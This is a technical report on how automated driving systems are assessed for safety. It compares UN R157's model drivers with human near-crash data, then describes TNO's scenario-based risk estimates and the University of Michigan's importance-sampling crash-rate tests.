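
$$d(b) = 0.75\left(\frac{u_1 + u_{next}}{2} - u_2\right) + \frac{(u_{next} - u_2)^2}{2b}$$

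Setting b to 4 gives the safe distance and 6 gives the unsafe one, with the same straight line between them. If the model's current braking will slow it to the other car's speed within the reaction time, the safe and unsafe distances both equal the distance needed for that braking.

When the critical grade is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive grade. When it is above 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical grade, up to 6 m/s². Braking begins after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and builds up at 12.65 m/s³, the same rate as in the reaction-time model. In cut-outs and sudden braking, the model skips the sideways check because the obstacle is already in its lane. In a cut-out, the reaction time cannot start until the departing car is more than 0.375 metres off centre.

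### One cut-in, worked through

Take the cut-in from the start of this report. The system is doing 110 km/h and a car doing 80 km/h moves in 10 metres ahead, so the speed difference is 8.33 m/s. Suppose that the car moves sideways at 1 m/s, that it is 1.9 metres wide in a lane of 3.5 metres, and that the 10 metres is the gap when its tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. The reaction-time model noticed the car 0.725 seconds earlier, when the gap was 16 metres. From that moment, it needs the following distance:

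| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the risk | 0.4 s | 3.3 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 6.3 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.8 s | 2.4 m |
| Total | 2.55 s | 16.5 m |

The model driver has 16 metres but needs 16.5 to match the car's speed, so it hits the car with a remaining speed difference of about 10 km/h. The crash counts as unpreventable. If the car moves in at 11 metres instead of 10, the model has 17 metres and matches speeds with half a metre to spare, so a crash counts as preventable. An automated system that crashes has therefore failed in the second case but not in the first.

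Unlike the reaction-time model, the fuzzy safety model classes the crash in the 10-metre cut-in as avoidable. Its 0.75-second delay starts as soon as the other car moves sideways, when the gap is still about 19 metres. Even if it never braked harder than 4 m/s², it would slow to the other car's speed with about 3 metres left. The binding formula also requires the system to avoid this crash, because the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, which is above the limit of 1.04. So for an ordinary cut-in, the reaction-time model is more lenient than the regulation's formula.

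The model sets an even more lenient standard when the other car swerves in faster. At a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s, the other car crosses the line sooner after the model detects it, and the model needs a gap of 12.5 metres at the line instead of 10.5. A human driver would probably react faster to a sharper swerve, but the model's delay is fixed.

The fuzzy model has the reverse problem. Suppose a car 60 metres ahead in the next lane, again doing 80 km/h, drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s. It would take 8 seconds to reach the model driver's path, but the model brakes at 4 m/s² because the sideways check finds a conflict (for cars 4.5 metres long) and the proactive grade is already 1. That drift is barely faster than ordinary wandering, since sideways speeds stayed below 0.17 m/s 90% of the time in the driving without lane changes that Olleja describes.

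### Thirty-eight near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with real drivers in emergencies. It used recordings from SHRP2, an American study that fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search for dangerous cut-ins found 685 events, of which three were crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, dropping those in which the driver was distracted or steered instead of braking. The researchers excluded 13 more because the video was poor or the start of braking was unclear. The remaining 38 were all near-crashes, so the validation includes no cases in which the human driver failed to avoid a crash.

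The researchers used counterfactual simulation, as in Waymo's Chandler study. They reconstructed the path of the car cutting in from the video, removed the human driver's braking from the following car, and let that car continue at constant speed until the model braked. The car cutting in kept to its recorded path. When the following car never braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Reaction-time model | Fuzzy safety model |
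|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked earlier than the human | | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference in timing | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Other car still fully in its own lane at that moment | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The reaction-time model crashed in three of the 24 events where doing nothing would have led to a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, when a fixed delay does the most harm. The fuzzy safety model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and once for a car still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had already found that their model often braked in everyday German motorway traffic for cars that stayed in their lane.

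With only three crashes, the true share in events like these could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. The selection also favors the humans, since a near-crash is by definition a crash that somebody avoided, but this can't have made much difference because the original 685 events included only three crashes. The timing results are stronger evidence because both differences are too large to be due to chance.

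The comparison also depends on who the human drivers were. In the preprint of the same paper, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) report that 66% of the drivers in their sample were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed American drivers. The study also found near-crashes mainly by looking for harsh braking or swerving, so it tended to miss drivers who saw the problem early and slowed gently. The researchers believe their sample was closer to average drivers, or worse, than to competent and careful ones. If so, a competent and careful model should brake earlier than these drivers did, and the reaction-time model does worse than the 0.5 seconds suggests. This would justify some of the fuzzy model's early braking, but would hardly justify its braking for a car two lanes over.

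The two errors have opposite effects on approval. If a model brakes too late, some crashes that ordinary people prevent count as unpreventable, so a dangerous system can pass. A model that brakes at the first slight drift will already have slowed down if the other car then swerves in. The crash then counts as preventable even if no careful human would have reacted to the drift, so a good system can fail. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the models need substantial improvement if they are to be part of regulations. They recommend adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and testing the models on near-crashes and crashes as well as everyday driving.

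### The case for fixed models

A fixed model has practical advantages over more realistic ones. Anyone can repeat the calculation above and get the same answer. A manufacturer knows the requirement before designing the car, and the authority needs no access to a company's driving data. NIEON, by contrast, depends on annotators and on a statistical model that Waymo fitted itself. A fixed model also gives every authority the same standard. Countries that apply the regulation recognize each other's approvals, so if each authority used its own idea of a careful driver, manufacturers could seek approval from the most lenient one.

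These are good reasons to write down a model, but they don't justify the particular numbers. The regulation gives no sources for the reaction-time model's parameters. Olleja's thesis traces them to what appears to be a small group of drivers in a Japanese driving simulator, with no evidence that they were especially competent or careful. The annex's charts for the reaction-time model still stop at 60 km/h, although the regulation's speed limit is now 130 km/h.

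The models are also less repeatable than they look, because the tester must first reduce a real cut-in to a few parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared real scenarios with simplified versions and found that the choice of parameters significantly changed the simulated outcomes. The size of the effect depended on the type of scenario, the driver model and the criterion. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), for example, describes a cut-in by its initial gap, the following car's speed and the ratio of the two speeds. That leaves out sideways speed, which changed the verdict in the example above. De Gelder and Op den Camp propose other parameters that stay closer to the original events, which would improve the inputs but would not make either model driver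 behave more like a human.

No amendment has addressed the criticism so far. As of December 2025, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) listed four supplements to the current version. Their summaries cover matters such as data storage, electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles, and none mentions the model drivers.

Research has produced parts of a better model, but nobody has yet combined them into a tested replacement for the regulation's models. Olleja's thesis describes a rule that detects a lane change when a car reaches a sideways speed of 0.15 m/s, or when it is moving toward the line and within 5 centimetres of it. This rule would detect a fast swerve earlier than a fixed distance does, though it gives some false alarms. The thesis also describes NIEON as promising because its reaction depends on how surprising the situation is, but criticises it for leaving out urgency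 and assuming superhuman attention.

### Why a perfect record gives no crash rate

Even with perfect model drivers, passing every preventable case tested would show only that a system avoids a crash in those cases. It would not show how often the system crashes, because a crash rate requires data on exposure, and the verdicts include none. The verdicts also set no limit on the probability of a crash in the unpreventable cases.

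Two systems that both pass every preventable case would have identical test results, but their crash rates could differ. For example, if one meets one unpreventable cut-in per million kilometres, the other meets five, and each crashes in half of them, their rates would be 0.5 and 2.5 crashes per million kilometres.

The difference between them may lie in how they drive. Each test takes the system's initial speed as given, although the system set that speed itself. In the worked example, the reaction-time model needs a gap of 10.5 metres at the line when it passes the slower car at 110 km/h, but only 5.9 metres at 100 km/h. A system that passes slower traffic faster therefore meets more cut-ins that count as unpreventable, and the test does not penalize it for them. The regulation separately requires the system to anticipate cut-ins, but the preventability test doesn't measure this.

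All three situations also begin with something another vehicle does. If a system brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it, the crash fits none of them, however often such crashes happen.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* points out that the phrase "competent and careful human driver" could refer to any suitable measure of performance, including accident statistics. To predict such statistics from simulation, an analyst would have to know how often each kind of cut-in, cut-out and sudden braking happens on real motorways.

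## TNO's risk estimate for automated driving on Dutch highways

The Dutch research organisation TNO collects data of this kind and uses them to estimate risk. Its researchers search recordings of ordinary driving for each type of traffic situation, count how often it occurs, and simulate how a system would handle it. De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, express the result as a rate of injuries per hour of driving:

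$$\text{Risk} \le \sum_{C} \lambda_C \, p_C \, s_C$$

C is a scenario category, TNO's term for a type of situation such as a cut-in, and λ_C is its exposure per hour. p_C is the probability that an encounter with it ends in a crash, and s_C is the average probability that the crash injures somebody. The two sides are equal if no categories overlap.

### Finding and counting the cut-ins

TNO's worked example uses recordings from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, in daylight and good weather. The route included urban and rural roads, but the drivers averaged 95 km/h (6,000 km in 63 hours), so most of the distance must have been on highways.

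Software combines the sensor readings into a track for each nearby vehicle and tags every moment of the track with labels such as "changing lane" or "braking". A cut-in is a sequence of tags in which a vehicle changes lane and, during the change, becomes the vehicle directly ahead. A search of the tags found 297 cut-ins (4.71 per hour), 1,300 cases in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, and 291 in which the car approached a slower vehicle.

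TNO has much more highway data in its scenario database, StreetWise. In *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos report 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European highway driving. In the Netherlands, they found 2,195 in about 35,000 km, or one every 16 km, compared with one every 20 km on the test route.

Analysts often assume that such counts follow a Poisson distribution, as they would if cut-ins happened independently and at a constant rate. The hourly counts in the worked example clearly did not fit this distribution for any of the three categories. The rate probably varies with the road, the driver and the time of day, so 4.71 per hour is an average for that mix of driving. A system that people use mainly in rush-hour traffic would need its own count.

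### From 297 cut-ins to a crash probability

Replaying the 297 recorded cut-ins would say little about a system that crashes in one cut-in out of a thousand. TNO therefore uses them to estimate how probable every possible cut-in is, including those that nobody recorded. It describes each one by three numbers, taken when the other vehicle enters the lane: the gap, the other vehicle's speed and the car's own speed. It then fits a probability density by kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and averages them:

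$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here x is any combination of the three numbers, x_i is the i-th recorded cut-in, N is 297, d is 3, K is the bell curve and h sets its width. The density allows only near-copies of the recordings if h is too small, and gives weight to combinations that rarely happen if h is too large. TNO chooses the h that makes each recorded cut-in most probable under a density fitted to all the others.

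This method preserves the relationships between the numbers. In the StreetWise data, drivers who cut in less than a second ahead of the car tended to have a smaller speed difference. Treating gap and speed difference as independent would generate too many cut-ins with both a short gap and a large speed difference, the kind that cause crashes.

A description with only three numbers is crude, since it omits the sideways speed and treats the other vehicle's forward speed as constant. But each extra number makes the density harder to estimate from the same data. As a compromise, De Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, describe a scenario by its speeds at many moments, calculate which few combinations of those values account for most of the variation, and fit the density to those combinations.

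The simulated system in the worked example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead and does not steer. It is a driver assistance system, far simpler than an ADS. At highway speeds, a single equation determines how it follows another vehicle:

$$a = 0.23\,\bigl(g - 5 - 1.1\,v\bigr) + 0.07\,(v_{lead} - v)$$

The acceleration a depends on the gap g, the car's speed v and the speed of the vehicle ahead, in metres and seconds. The car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². In the 10-metre cut-in, with the car at 110 km/h and the other vehicle at 80 km/h, the car's target gap is almost 39 metres, so it brakes as hard as it can and matches speeds with about 4 metres still between them. It would crash if the starting gap were less than about 6 metres. The modelled car detects the other vehicle perfectly and brakes without delay, so the estimate includes no perception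 failures.

A simulated human driver acts as a backup. This driver takes over after a collision warning, with a reaction time that averages 0.92 seconds.

TNO simulated 10,000 cut-ins drawn at random from the density. It then fitted a second density to the 200 that came closest to a crash, drew 10,000 more from that, and used importance sampling to correct for the second set being more dangerous. TNO used an injury risk function, like the one in Waymo's Chandler study, to calculate the probability that each crash would cause a moderate injury or worse.

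TNO estimated 17.5 injuries from cut-ins per million hours of driving, or one every 57,000 hours. A later simulation left out the backup driver, who made almost no difference in cut-ins, and the system crashed in 0.188% of them. Together, these results imply that about one crash in 500 causes such an injury. The full calculation is 4.71 cut-ins per hour × 0.00188 crashes per cut-in × 0.002 injuries per crash.

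| Scenario category | Exposure per hour | Injuries per million hours, with backup driver | Injuries per million hours, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 5.7 | 231 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 17.5 | about 18 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 0.0008 | 98 |
| Total | | 23 | about 350 |

The last column is calculated from TNO's published figures and is more relevant to an ADS, which can't rely on a human to step in at once. Without the backup driver, the total risk is 15 times higher, and cut-ins go from the largest source to the smallest.

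### How certain the estimate is

In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) extended the method to calculate its uncertainty. They used the same recordings and cruise control, but counted crashes instead of injuries and left out the human driver. They separated three sources of error.

The error from running a limited number of simulations is the ordinary standard error of the weighted crash results.

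The error in the exposure comes from how much the counts vary from hour to hour. If m_i is the number of cut-ins in hour i, N the total and n the number of hours, then

$$\sigma_{exposure}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(m_i - \frac{N}{n}\right)^2$$

For cut-ins, σ is 0.52 per hour. The Poisson assumption would have given 0.27, making the count look almost twice as precise as it is.

The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate the error in the fitted density. They drew 297 cut-ins at random from the 297 recorded ones, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted a new density to the result. They then recalculated the crash probability by reweighting the simulations they already had. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimated probability depends on which cut-ins the car happened to encounter.

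If μ is the estimated crash probability and σ_μ combines its errors from the density and the simulations, the variance of the risk is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{Risk}) \approx \left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^2 \sigma_\mu^2 + \mu^2 \sigma_{exposure}^2 + \sigma_{exposure}^2 \, \sigma_\mu^2$$

| Scenario category | Crash probability | Error from the fitted density | Error from limited simulations | Crashes per hour |
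|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 0.73% | 0.15% | 0.013% | 0.151 ± 0.033 |
| Cut-in | 0.19% | 0.14% | 0.009% | 0.0089 ± 0.0066 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 0.92% | 0.51% | 0.013% | 0.042 ± 0.024 |

Most of the uncertainty in the risk estimate comes from the fitted density. For cut-ins, the density's error is 15 times the simulation error, and the first term of the formula accounts for 97% of the variance. The estimate is limited by the amount of recorded driving, since even an infinite number of simulations would reduce the total uncertainty by less than 1%.

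For cut-ins, one standard deviation is 75% of the estimate. If the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it to 10% would take about 3,500 hours of driving instead of 63, and errors in a fitted density can shrink more slowly than that. These figures are for a system that crashes about once every five hours across the three categories, which the researchers say is probably unacceptable. They expect an ADS to cause at most about one death in ten million hours, and say that showing this with enough certainty would probably take orders of magnitude more data.

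### The tail of the density

At a crash probability of 0.188%, the expected number of crashes in the 297 recorded cut-ins is about half a crash. The estimate therefore depends on the tail of the density, where there are few recordings or none and a single recording can change the result. For example, after about 37 hours, the car was driving at 100 km/h when it approached a vehicle doing 41 km/h. Adding that event visibly raised the estimated risk of approaching a slower vehicle.

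Bootstrapping captures only part of this problem, because it resamples the recorded events and can't add extreme ones that the car never encountered. It also misses a bias in the method. With less data, the best-fitting bell curves are wider, so they put more probability in the tail, which leads to more simulated crashes. The estimated crash probability fell as the researchers added hours of driving, and they expect this effect to fade with more data.

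The choice of density curve is a larger problem. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) used both kernel density estimation and normalizing flows to fit densities to 2,916 highway cut-ins from highD, a dataset recorded by drones. With normalizing flows, a neural network learns to stretch and bend a simple bell-shaped distribution until it matches the data. They based the simulated driver on the fuzzy safety model from UN Regulation No. 157.

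With the kernel density, the estimated crash probability was roughly 40 times higher. The researchers then checked both densities against cut-ins they had held back from the fitting. Normalizing flows described these better overall. For the most extreme cut-ins, the kernel density did better with 40% of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more data. The researchers conclude that they can't say which estimate is better because they don't know the true probability.

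A factor of 40 is much larger than an error of 75%, and the 2023 calculation doesn't include it because it assumes the kernel density is correct. The factor may be different for other systems, but whenever crashes happen only in the tail, two curves that fit the recordings about equally well can give very different crash rates. Another option is extreme value theory, which fits a separate curve to the most extreme observations, though that curve would also have to extend beyond the data. TNO has used this method to decide which cut-ins count as reasonably foreseeable.

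### Overlapping and missing categories

A scenario in which a car cuts in and then brakes belongs to two categories, so adding up the categories' risks counts it twice. TNO's researchers show that the exact total for two categories is the sum of their risks minus the risk of the scenarios they share. They accept the simple sum as an upper bound, which they argue is generally sufficient.

That is sound for the true risks but not necessarily for the simulated ones. In the simulated cut-ins, the other vehicle never brakes. In the simulations where the vehicle ahead does brake, the car starts out following at its preferred distance. So neither simulation includes a vehicle that moves in close and brakes immediately. Suppose the other vehicle in the 10-metre example brakes at 6 m/s² as it moves in. The cruise control can't brake harder than that, so the following car hits the vehicle 1.2 seconds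 later with the full speed difference of 30 km/h. This scenario counts twice towards exposure, but the sum doesn't include its extra danger.

The sum is also not an upper bound on the total risk if whole categories are missing. The worked example uses three categories. The 2021 paper suggests starting from an earlier list of 67 and says a complex ODD will probably need more. Op den Camp and colleagues write that StreetWise and similar databases are "far from complete".

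When TNO limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, the risk from a vehicle slowing down ahead rose about fiftyfold. If roads were that slippery for only 2% of driving time, the average risk in this category would double. TNO left the frequency of such weather and road conditions out of its estimate because it had no data on them and because they may also change how often each scenario occurs.

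Researchers have some ways to judge which scenarios a database is missing. De Gelder and Op den Camp compare the problem to estimating how many animal species live in an area from those seen so far. If many categories have turned up only once, there are probably others that nobody has recorded. Researchers can also list the conditions in the ODD and check that the database contains scenarios for each, but this will not find conditions that nobody thought to list. The check requires common labels, and TNO led the development of an international standard for categorising scenarios, which it describes in *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024).

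De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, add that the conditions a system meets may differ from those in its ODD, and that some are unknown in advance. They propose collecting scenarios after release as well. European projects are also linking the databases of different organisations, since no single organisation can record every road.

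### Traffic that responds to the system

The exposure of 4.71 cut-ins per hour comes from recordings of human drivers. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), which builds on TNO's approach, objects that exposure depends on the system. A system that keeps a longer gap than those drivers did gives other vehicles more room to move in, so it may meet more cut-ins. The longer gap may also make those cut-ins less dangerous. Risk could therefore rise or fall, and recordings of human driving can't show which.

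Other drivers may also behave differently once they recognise an automated vehicle. If they learn that it always yields, they may cut in more closely, which would change the density as well as the count.

TNO's researchers partly concede the point. The 2021 paper says the exposure needs to be reconsidered if the driver or other conditions differ once the system is in use. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) expect new scenarios to arise as road users change how they interact, and propose monitoring vehicles on the road to detect them. Monitoring could correct the risk estimate, but only after an authority has relied on that estimate to allow the vehicles on the road.

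### From a risk estimate to an approval

The United Nations' New Assessment/Test Method is a general framework for assessing automated driving. It combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release, but it does not specify how to turn the results into a measure of safety. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose the risk estimate as that measure. They argue that authorities need a result that experts can understand and that can be explained to politicians and the public.

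Under the proposal, the manufacturer would include the estimate in its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The authority could then require a positive risk balance or a system at least as good overall as existing ones. The estimate would not replace other legal requirements, so a system with a low estimated risk could still fail, for example because it follows other vehicles too closely.

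The European Union's SUNRISE project, which ran from 2022 to 2025, developed the UN approach into a detailed procedure called the Safety Assurance Framework. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Developers draw scenarios from linked databases, turn them into tests and assign each test to a simulator, a track or another environment. They check that the tests cover the ODD, evaluate the results and assemble the safety case, where exposure can be used as a weight. The last step before release is a decision to pass or fail the system.

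A pass-or-fail decision requires a limit and a rule for handling uncertainty. If the limit were 0.01 crashes per hour in cut-ins, the system would pass on TNO's estimate of 0.0089. But if the authority required 95% confidence that the true rate was below the limit, the system would fail, because the upper bound is about 0.02 if the errors follow a normal distribution. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest requiring such confidence as one option. This gives manufacturers a reason to collect more data, and it lets a much safer system pass with a less precise estimate. With the other kind of density, however, both the estimate and the bound might be far lower, so the authority would also have to specify how to fit the tail.

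The limit is still undecided, and Op den Camp and de Gelder consider it an open question how to turn the legal standards of unreasonable risk and competent, careful driving into numbers.

The procedure around the estimate is more developed. Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* (2025) reports that a vehicle approval authority has successfully demonstrated the framework. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *SUNRISE CCAM Safety Assurance Framework*, a June 2026 conference listing, calls it "fully operational".

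After approval, the framework uses in-service monitoring to check the assumed exposures against what the vehicles encounter. This could be quick for common events. A hundred vehicles together drive 63 hours in under 40 minutes, and their recordings would show how often people cut in on the ADS itself. The rare cut-ins that determine the crash rate would take far longer to collect.

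## The University of Michigan's crash-rate test by importance sampling

TNO simulates each type of situation separately, so its estimate leaves out cases where a car cuts in and then brakes. A University of Michigan group led by Henry Liu simulates whole trips through busy traffic, where such combinations can arise naturally. Crashes on these trips are rare, so the group makes other drivers' dangerous maneuvers more common than in real traffic and gives each resulting crash a smaller weight. This is importance sampling, which TNO used on a smaller scale for its cut-ins.

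The group published its assessment in two papers in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system. A level 4 system needs no human backup within its ODD, which here is city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in good weather. The assessment consists of the Behavioral Competency Test, which uses set scenarios, and the Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

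### Fourteen driving skills

The competency test resembles a driving test for people. It covers 14 skills with 783 test cases, and the researchers run each case three times. The driving system fails a skill if it has even one collision while being tested on it.

To build the cut-in cases, the Michigan researchers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public set of traffic recordings. They graded each combination of gap and speed difference by how hard the system would have to brake. High-risk cases require braking harder than 4.41 m/s², a level that only about 1% of the recorded drivers exceeded. The researchers left out cases in which no car could avoid a crash and cases that need almost no braking.

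Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It also passed six in the earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), but not the same six.

| Situation | Runs (2026) | Runs with a collision | 2026 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 153 | 71% | Fail | Fail |
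| Another car turns left across the path | 297 | 56% | Fail | Fail |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 222 | 46% | Fail | Fail |
| Autoware turns right | 111 | 32% | Fail | Fail |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 120 | 7% | Fail | Pass |
| Another car turns right ahead | 216 | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 273 | 3% | Fail | Pass |
| Cut-in | 108 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 108 | 0% | Pass | Fail |

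It passed the other four both times: following a car, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, handling a stopped car that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. The researchers changed many of the test cases between the versions, and the software may have changed too, so the four reversals have no single explanation. They do show that a pass means little when the true collision rate is a few percent.

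Some collisions happened in low-risk cases. In two such cases at a roundabout, Autoware passed just ahead of a joining car and then braked almost to a standstill, and the other car hit it in all six runs.

Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each pass and aim for 95% in the cut-in cases. Their calculation assumes that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones. For cut-ins, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero, so the 95% depends on an assumption that the test doesn't check.

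### Simulated drivers who make mistakes

The Driving Intelligence Test takes place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot main road. Each run is one lap, and the traffic differs from run to run. A run ends early if the automated vehicle crashes.

A traffic model controls the other vehicles. When the vehicles have positions and speeds s, the model assigns a probability P(u|s) to each action u, such as braking gently or changing lane. These probabilities come from recorded driving. If drivers 20 metres behind a slower car braked gently in 70% of recorded cases, simulated drivers in that position should do so about as often.

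For Mcity, the group used existing formulas for how drivers follow other vehicles and change lanes. According to Liu and colleagues, the settings for following come from two American datasets of recorded driving, while those for lane changes are the traffic simulator's defaults. Simulated drivers using these formulas never crash, so the group added human error by giving each driver a small chance, at each time step, of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while.

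The researchers then adjusted how often each kind of lapse occurs until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. If A_{k,i} is the number of crashes of type k that lapse i causes, and I_i is the factor by which they scale that lapse up or down, the predicted frequency of crash type k is

$$\hat R_k = \sum_i A_{k,i}\, I_i$$

Liu and colleagues chose factors between 0.5 and 2 that brought these frequencies as close as possible to the real ones, ran the simulation again and repeated the adjustment. Afterwards, the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. Because the model had been tuned to those same records, the match mainly shows that the tuning worked, although Liu and colleagues say it confirms that the simulation is realistic.

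The group also developed a model that learns more directly from recordings. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on recorded vehicle paths to reproduce how drivers interact, and added two components to make the dangerous events it generates more realistic.

### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Let x stand for everything the other road users do in a run, P(x) for its probability in natural traffic, and f(x) for the probability that the system then crashes. The crash probability per run is

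$$\theta = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

Plain Monte Carlo draws runs from P, while importance sampling draws them from a different distribution, q, which contains more dangerous runs. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves θ unchanged:

$$\theta = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)$$

The ratio W(x) = P(x)/q(x) is the weight of a run. The sum is now the average weighted outcome of runs drawn from q, so the estimate from n runs is

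$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\, y_i$$

where y_i is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. This estimate is unbiased, which means that if testers repeated the whole campaign many times, their estimates would average out at θ. The only condition is that q must give some probability to every run that could happen in natural traffic and end in a crash.

In an invented example, a system meets an aggressive cut-in in one run in 10,000 and crashes in 1% of those runs, so its risk is one crash per million runs. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 million runs to produce about 100 crashes. If the tester instead puts an aggressive cut-in into half of all runs, each run with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Then 20,000 runs include 10,000 cut-ins and about 100 crashes, and the estimated risk is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error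 is about 10%, the same as for the 100 million plain runs.

The saving depends on the weights of the crashes. The average of W²y over runs drawn from q is Σ q(x)W(x)²f(x). Since qW = P, this equals Σ P(x)W(x)f(x), or θ times $\bar W$, where $\bar W$ is the average weight of the crashes that would happen in natural traffic. The variance of the estimate is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\theta}{n}\left(\bar W - \theta\right)$$

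In plain Monte Carlo, every weight is 1. In the example, $\bar W$ is 0.0002, so the test needs 1/5,000 as many runs as plain Monte Carlo.

*Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) notes that an ideal q would reduce the variance to zero. It would draw only runs that end in a crash, all with the same weight. But testers could construct it only if they already knew which runs end in a crash. In practice they have to guess, unless they use a method such as subset simulation that works toward the crashes in stages.

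### One driver at one moment

A lap of Mcity involves many vehicles making many decisions, and the weight of the lap is a product over its time steps:

$$W(x) = \prod_{k} \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

The system's own behavior is the same under P and q, so it cancels out, and the testers don't need to know how the software works. A time step where the simulator changes nothing contributes a factor of 1.

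The product of the other factors can grow quickly. Suppose that at each dangerous moment the simulator raises the chance of a bad maneuver from almost nothing to 10%. If the driver behaves normally anyway, that moment multiplies the lap's weight by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. After 20 such moments the weight is 8, and after 50 it is 194. One lap in 194 gets through 50 moments without a bad maneuver, but if the system crashes on that lap for some other reason, the crash counts 194 times. A few such laps can dominate the estimate, or the sample may include none of them.

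The group therefore changes as little as possible. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that sparse changes to natural traffic were enough to greatly reduce the number of test miles. At each time step, the simulator calculates how critical each action of each nearby vehicle would be:

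$$V(u \mid s) = P(u \mid s) \times P(\text{crash} \mid s, u)$$

An action scores highly if real drivers sometimes take it and it would probably cause a crash. The simulator adds up the scores of each vehicle's actions and selects the vehicle with the highest total, C(s). The others keep driving naturally. If every total is zero, all the vehicles drive naturally. Because the system under test is a black box, the researchers estimate the crash probability for a model of a human driver instead.

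Liu and colleagues describe the selected vehicle's new behavior as a weighted average of its natural behavior and the critical actions. With a share α for natural behavior, that is

$$q(u \mid s) = \alpha\, P(u \mid s) + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{V(u \mid s)}{C(s)}$$

The printed formula, 3,000 × V/C, can't be a probability distribution because its values add up to 3,000. According to the 2025 version, the simulator multiplies the natural probability of each predicted collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. A dangerous lapse with a natural probability of one in a million at some moment would then have a probability of 3 in 1,000, and its weight would include a factor of 1/3,000.

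### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to learn when the other vehicles should do something dangerous. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, the largest speedup the group has reported.

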